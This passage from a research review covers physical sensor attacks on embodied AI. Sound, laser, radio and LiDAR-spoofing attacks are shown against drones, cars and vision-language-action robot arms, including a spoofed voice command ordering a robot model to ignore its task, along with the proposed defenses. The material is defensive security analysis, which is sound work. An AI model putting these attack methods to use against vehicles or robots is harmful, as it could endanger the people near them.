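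The closest work to the missing end-to-end test concerns drones. A drone's camera often sits on a gimbal, a motorized mount that uses inertial sensors to keep the camera level, so here the vulnerable part is known to exist. In *Banshee*, Li, Brewington and colleagues (2026) used sound to make the gimbal drift until the drone's software lost the person or vehicle it was following, or switched to another. The attack disrupted tracking in 93.6 percent of simulated trials and 95.5 percent of trials with a commercial drone, some of them in flight. These figures count tracking errors and do not measure where the drone flew. The main version of the attack also assumes that someone has already secretly attached a device to the drone.

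In June 2026, Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory reported in *Giving AI a Headache* that a camera can be vulnerable to sound even without a stabilizer. They used low, mostly audible sound, which fades more slowly in air than ultrasound. They pointed a webcam at 100 pictures on a monitor and ran the video through YOLOv11, a newer detector. At the most disruptive frequencies, the detection rate fell by nearly 10 percent and the detector mislabeled some objects.

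Unlike Poltergeist, this attack physically shakes the camera and involves no motion sensor. It could in principle affect many more devices. However, the researchers fixed the webcam rigidly to the speaker, which shook it directly, so their claim that such attacks could work over long distances is untested. The effect was small even with the two in contact.

### AMpLe attacks

Ji and colleagues place Poltergeist in a wider class of attacks they call "AMpLe", from "injecting physics into Adversarial Machine Learning". An AMpLe attack combines a physical weakness in hardware with a machine-learning model's weakness to adversarial examples. The physical signal has to carry information, so that the model misreads the sensor's false output in a way that helps the attacker. The researchers expect future versions to use light, radio, magnetic fields or heat.

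This idea fills a gap in the lab's earlier equations for sensor attacks, which left out the neural network. The claim that Poltergeist is the first attack of its class is more doubtful, because the paper cites a 2020 attack that seems to fit the definition. That attack projected light into a camera to make a classifier misclassify images. Poltergeist is more clearly new in reaching the model through an auxiliary sensor, which takes no pictures.

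The hiding attack may not fit the definition well. If any heavy blur hides a car, the attack hardly depends on the machine-learning part of the definition. The creating and altering attacks are better examples of the class, but they worked less reliably on the phone.

### Defenses

Ji and colleagues propose defenses for each stage of the attack but did not test them. The most direct is to surround the inertial sensor with sound-absorbing material. A better filter could remove the fast vibration before the sensor measures it, so that it isn't mistaken for slow movement. A microphone could also warn the system of suspicious sound. All of these defenses would protect the sensor regardless of what the detector does, but they require hardware changes.

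Software could instead try to remove the blur using only the picture and not the inertial sensors, but the researchers warn that this could make detection slower and less accurate. Makers could also retrain detectors on blurred pictures, though this may make them worse in other conditions. Zhu and colleagues tested several ways of cleaning up pictures against their patch, including compression and smoothing. The stronger settings stopped some attacks but also made the detector worse at its normal job. They suggest also checking picture quality and giving less weight to what the detector finds in a poor picture.

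Sensor fusion seems the most promising defense for a car, because sound that blurs a camera's images doesn't affect a LiDAR's laser pulses. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, found that models combining a camera with LiDAR were usually more accurate than single-sensor models and harder to fool through one sensor. But the benefit depends on how the model combines the two. *Fusion Is Not Enough* describes an attack on such models through the camera alone, even though they usually rely more on LiDAR.

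In a separate project, the lab showed that LiDAR can also be attacked. Jin, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *PLA-LiDAR*, built a laser device that could add up to 4,200 false points to a LiDAR's picture of its surroundings, 20 times as many as earlier work. By timing the laser to the LiDAR's scan, they could arrange the points into chosen shapes, which they used to create false objects and hide real ones. They tested these attacks on two commercial LiDARs and three detectors. Another team, Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2023), in *You Can't See Me*, removed an obstacle's points instead. They tested the effect on three fusion models and, in a driving simulator, on the car's decisions.

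Fusion still makes an attack harder. To make a car brake for a false truck, an attacker would have to make the camera and the LiDAR both show the truck in the same place at the same moment. On the phone camera, a false truck appeared in fewer than half the frames, even with the speaker 10 centimeters away. Newer LiDARs also vary the timing of their pulses, which *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) describes as an effective defense against false points added to a scan.

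Hiding objects is harder to prevent. According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026), earlier tests showed that neither varied timing nor distinctive pulses stop a jammer from making a LiDAR miss pedestrians. An attacker who jams the LiDAR and blurs the camera does not need to create matching false detections in both. As with the jammed parking sensors of 2016, the car's safety would then depend on whether its software treats missing data as a clear road or as a reason to stop.

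## Sensor attacks on robots and the lab's part in embodied AI security

Poltergeist's road test showed only an object detector's mistakes, because the phone in the car was not connected to the steering or brakes. The lab later attacked a robot arm, which let the researchers measure what the machine did. This work is part of research on embodied AI, which senses and acts in the physical world through a body such as a car or a robot arm. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) report in *China's Embodied AI* that China has embraced embodied AI as a route to artificial general intelligence, while many scientists and large companies in the United States and Europe put more hope in language models.

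### From picture to movement

Conventional robots use separate programs to find objects in a camera image, plan a path, and drive the motors. A vision-language-action (VLA) model does all of this in one neural network. It takes in camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the red block", and outputs movements.

Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, describe the three parts of such a model. A visual encoder turns each patch of the image into a list of numbers, a language model combines these with the words of the instruction, and an action decoder turns the result into commands for the arm and gripper. Mathematically, the model is a rule π that gives the probability of each possible action *a* at time *t*:

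π(aₜ | v₁…vₜ, s₁…sₜ, l)

Here *v* stands for the camera images so far, *s* for the robot's measurements of its joints (which some models don't use), and *l* for the instruction. Most training is by imitation, in which people steer a robot through a task, often by remote control, and the model learns to give high probability to the actions they chose. Few of these demonstrations are likely to include laser glare or ultrasonic blur in the camera images.

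A false reading can also be harder to catch in a VLA model. An object detector gives labels and confidence scores that other software can check before anything moves. But Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* that a VLA model may not expose its view of the world or its plan. They add that errors can build up, because a wrong movement changes what the camera sees next, and the model bases its next movement on that image. Many models also plan several movements from a single image, so one bad image can affect the whole sequence.

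The same feedback can help a robot recover, since it may see that it has missed an object and try again. A separate program can still limit the arm's speed or force. The lab's experiments did not compare VLA models with conventional robots under the same attack, so the greater danger is plausible but unmeasured.

### Eight attacks in a simulator

In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe their work as the first systematic study of physical sensor attacks on VLA models. All but one of the ten researchers were at Zhejiang University, and the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence published the paper in March 2026. The researchers chose eight attacks from earlier research, much of it the lab's own, and studied what each would do to a robot.

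Six of the attacks target cameras. One covers the picture with laser glare, and another projects a false image into the scene or onto the lens. A third, from work the lab published in 2022, uses a flickering laser to add colored stripes. Many cameras record a picture line by line, so the laser colors only some of the lines. GlitchHiker, from 2023, uses radio interference to corrupt picture data on its way from the camera's chip to the processor, and Lu and colleagues treat its two effects as separate attacks. If lines of the picture go missing, the software misreads the colors of the lines that follow, and purple stripes appear. If the interference disrupts the memory addresses, the software joins parts of different pictures together. The sixth attack, Poltergeist, uses sound to blur the picture.

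The two microphone attacks build largely on DolphinAttack, the lab's 2017 method for sending inaudible commands to voice assistants. One jams the microphone with ultrasonic noise, and the other spoofs it by adding a false command to the user's own.

Physical attacks take a long time to repeat, so the researchers simulated their effects on a computer. They used a real camera to record laser glare and projected images, then overlaid these on the simulator's images. For the stripes, the stitched pictures and the blur, they used effects and methods from the earlier papers. For the microphone attacks, they changed the text of the instruction, either replacing it with "None" or adding an order to ignore it and stay still.

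They tested four models on LIBERO, a simulator of tabletop tasks, and measured the task success rate, the share of attempts in which a robot completes its task. LIBERO has four groups of tasks, and each range below runs from a model's worst group to its best.

| Model | No attack | Strong blur | Strong laser stripes | Strong light projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 53.7–88.4% | 0% | 0–11.8% | 11.2–66.8% |
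| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.5–98.4% | 9.4–90.8% | 51.8–95.4% | 81.4–98.4% |
| pi0 | 85.2–98.8% | 30.8–83.4% | 40.4–96.0% | 77.0–97.8% |
| pi0-fast | 60.2–96.8% | 41.4–96.0% | 51.0–94.0% | 59.0–98.0% |

OpenVLA failed every task under strong blur and completed only 2 to 11 percent of them under weak blur. The other models did much better. In the strongest simulation of laser glare, where the laser pattern made up 90 percent of each image, pi0 still completed 24 to 78 percent of its tasks.

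Lu and colleagues attribute this resilience partly to the use of several cameras. They also suspect that pi0 and pi0-fast have memorized which movements go with which scene, which could let a model complete a familiar task while seeing very little. In the test without an instruction, OpenVLA-OFT still completed 97.6 percent of tasks in a group where each scene goes with one task, but only 10.2 percent in a group where the same scene could call for different tasks. High scores in the simulator may therefore partly reflect familiarity with it, which would help less in an unfamiliar kitchen.

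Adding an order to stay still cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate to between 0 and 7 percent, while pi0-fast stayed near its normal rate in most groups. According to Lu and colleagues, OpenVLA-OFT was more vulnerable to the false instruction because it has a component that makes it follow instructions more closely. A robot that stays still is usually safe, but the task success rate counts this as a failure, just as it would if the robot hit someone.

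### The same attacks on a robot arm

The researchers then used a Franka Panda robot arm with one camera facing the tabletop and another on the gripper. They trained the models further on an hour of remote-controlled demonstrations in which the arm picked up blocks and put them down elsewhere. The table gives the number of successes in ten trials.

| Attack | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | pi0 | pi0-fast |
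|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Laser glare | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Light projection | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Purple stripes (radio) | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Stitched pictures (radio) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Laser color stripes | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Acoustic blur | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Microphone jamming | 0 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Microphone spoofing | 3 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Under the camera attacks, the arm completed its task in 12 of 240 trials, compared with 33 of 40 without an attack. This is the end-to-end test that Poltergeist lacked, though on a robot arm rather than a car. The failures included dropping a held object, hitting something, picking up the wrong object and moving erratically. Lu and colleagues do not report how often each happened, so it is unclear how many failures were dangerous.

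Ten trials can establish a large effect but not an exact rate. If a robot's true success rate is *p*, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰. That chance drops to 5 percent when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

Using a one-sided 95 percent bound, 0 successes out of 10 is therefore compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26 percent, and 10 out of 10 suggests a true rate of at least 74 percent. For pi0's single success under blur, the upper bound is about 39 percent, so chance clearly doesn't explain its fall from ten successes to one. OpenVLA's fall from five to three under microphone spoofing could easily be due to chance.

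Lu and colleagues see "strong alignment" between these results and the simulation, and for some attacks the two do agree. Laser glare was among the most damaging attacks in both settings, and the spoofed command stopped OpenVLA-OFT in both but had little effect on pi0-fast.

Light projection is an exception. At every simulated strength, pi0-fast completed between 59 and 98 percent of its tasks, about the same as with no attack, but on the real arm it failed all ten trials. Even if its true success rate were 59 percent, it would fail every trial in only about one of 7,000 sets of ten trials. The purple stripes show a similar gap, with 54 to 99 percent success in the simulator and none on the arm. So the simulator was useful for finding attacks that work, but it is a poor guide to which attacks a robot can withstand.

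The gap could have several causes. The arm had a different task from those in the simulator, and the models learned from only an hour of demonstrations. A real projector may also light up much more of the scene than the simulated overlay did. The researchers do not report a trial with a harmless disturbance, such as an extra lamp, which would have shown whether the newly trained models failed at any unfamiliar change in the picture.

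Acoustic blur needs a camera with image stabilization, but the description of the arm's cameras does not mention stabilization. The main text also does not give the distances between the attack equipment and the sensors. The 2016 tests on the Tesla showed that distance can determine whether an attack is a realistic threat.

An attacker may not need lasers or ultrasound to disrupt a robot. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) describes a printed pattern that cut the success rate of a different arm running OpenVLA from 72 to 12 percent on one task and from 58 to 8 percent on another. Such a patch is an adversarial example, like stickers on a road sign, and not a sensor attack. Lu and colleagues argue that sensor attacks are stealthier because the attacker can switch them on and off, whereas a patch stays in view. That advantage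 is less obvious for a projector, because anyone in the room can see its light.

### Retraining and cross-checking

After Poltergeist, Ji's team had suggested retraining detectors on blurred pictures but had not tried it. Lu and colleagues tested a version of this idea called adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs as well as clean ones. They mixed images from all six camera attacks into the training data, at a rate of 30 percent.

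Against medium blur, OpenVLA improved from almost complete failure to success rates of 57, 67 and 46 percent on three groups of tasks. On the fourth group, which has long tasks with several steps, it reached only 8 percent. Against medium light projection, its results barely changed on most groups and got slightly worse on the long tasks. The other three models had less room to improve because the attacks had lowered their success rates less.

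The researchers report an average loss of about 3 percent on clean images. This matches OpenVLA's results, but the average loss across all four models was about 1.4 percentage points. The largest loss was pi0's drop from 85.2 to 77.4 percent on long tasks.

Their claim of robustness to "out-of-distribution" disturbances, meaning ones unlike the training data, is stronger than the test supports, because the retrained models were tested on the same six types of attack used in their retraining. A stronger test would leave one type out of training and use it in the evaluation. The reported tests of retrained models also took place only in the simulator, which had already poorly predicted the arm's response to light projection.

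Researchers at the University of Arizona have proposed a defense that needs no examples of attacks. Wang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, start from the fact that a robot measures the positions of its own joints without using a camera. From these measurements, the shape of the arm and the position of the camera, their program calculates where the arm should appear in the image. It then looks at the model's internal features to see where the model has located the arm. The mismatch is

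D = √(Σ πₖ dₖ²)

where πₖ is the share of the evidence for the robot that falls in image patch *k*, and dₖ is the distance from that patch to the nearest one where the arm should be. A large D suggests an attack, and the program then makes the model ignore the patches that contribute most to the mismatch.

A real robot arm running OpenVLA succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without an attack, 5 of 20 with an adversarial patch in view, and 16 of 20 with both the patch and the defense. The program detected the attack in all 20 defended trials. Twenty trials are few, but they provide evidence from a real robot, which the lab's retraining lacks.

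Wang, Xu and Li tested their defense on patches and on images with an extra robot arm added, but not on sensor attacks. It might well detect heavy blur, because blur should make the arm harder for the model to locate. Recovery seems less likely, because ignoring a few parts of the image works when the disturbance is in one place, but blur and glare can cover the whole image. The researchers acknowledge that an attack could also change how the model perceives an object without affecting how it perceives the arm. The method also relies on accurate joint measurements, which come from sensors that someone might attack.

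### The lab's influence on the field

The lab's leaders have also addressed robot security well beyond sensors. In 2025 Xu, Ji, Yan and their colleague Yushi Cheng set out a framework, written in Chinese, for analysing embodied AI in the information, physical and social domains. It covers the security of the robot's body, interactions and applications, and proposes principles and measures for governing the technology as well as protecting it.

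*具身智能安全* ("Embodied Intelligence Security"; Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers similar themes. It reports on a meeting on embodied AI security held by the China Computer Federation, a professional association, and summarizes the views of more than 20 experts from universities and companies, including the robot maker Unitree. Xu chaired the meeting with Haojin Zhu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and Ji gave a talk. Xuancun Lu, lead author of *Phantom Menace*, was the first of the report's seven compilers.

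Ji described attacks in which sound, light or electromagnetic signals enter through a robot's sensors, motors or power supply and then exploit a weakness in its algorithms. These attacks extend the lab's earlier idea of combining physical signals with adversarial machine learning. He argued that engineers should build protection into sensors when designing them, and compared this to editing genes before birth instead of vaccinating afterwards.

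Participants in that session agreed that attacks crossing from the physical world into software could cause serious, system-wide harm. They called for robust algorithms together with protected sensors and motors. This is close to Ji's position, but others argued for it too. Zhu counted sensor spoofing among the risks, and Pengfei Hu of Shandong University called for defenses that combine acoustic, optical, electromagnetic and electrical methods.

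The meeting report ends by proposing security standards and a testing platform that would cover a robot's whole life cycle. It also recommends making key hardware and software in China and training specialists across several disciplines. Participants wanted clearer laws on who is liable when a robot or self-driving car causes an accident. The report shows that the lab had a leading part in organizing the discussion and writing it up. It is weaker evidence that the lab influenced policy, because the recommendations come from a professional association and are not binding.

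Three 2026 surveys by researchers outside the lab make limited use of its work. Li, Yin and colleagues list 11 attacks on VLA models in operation, and *Phantom Menace* is the only one they label a sensor attack. They use it to illustrate how a physical signal can corrupt data before any software processes it. The paper seems to have given sensor attacks a place in the field's classifications, but Li, Yin and colleagues do not examine its results or build on its method.

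Liu and colleagues link 29 of the 58 attack studies they collected to perception and sensors. *Phantom Menace* is one of them, and most of the others they discuss under that heading alter images, patches or objects. They warn that such counts measure researchers' attention rather than practical risk, and that evidence from real robots is still weaker than evidence from digital tests.

The third survey, *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), cites the lab's 2016 and 2018 work on ultrasonic sensors as forerunners. These are two of 20 entries in a table of attacks on motion and position sensors. The table lists the 2016 study under spoofing, although the study's most serious results, in which a Tesla drove into people, came from jamming. Such citations show that later researchers know of the work, but not that they have used its findings.

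The same table lists work by other groups, including Son and colleagues, whose acoustic attack on drones came before the lab's tests on cars. In 2023 Jang and colleagues used electromagnetic interference to disrupt communication between a drone's inertial sensor and its flight controller.

Policy researchers have also written about the subject. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) discuss physical harm from malicious use alongside mass surveillance and economic effects. The lab was one of several groups drawing attention to the security of embodied AI in 2025. Its most distinctive contribution was to study physical signals in a field that had mostly studied altered images and text.
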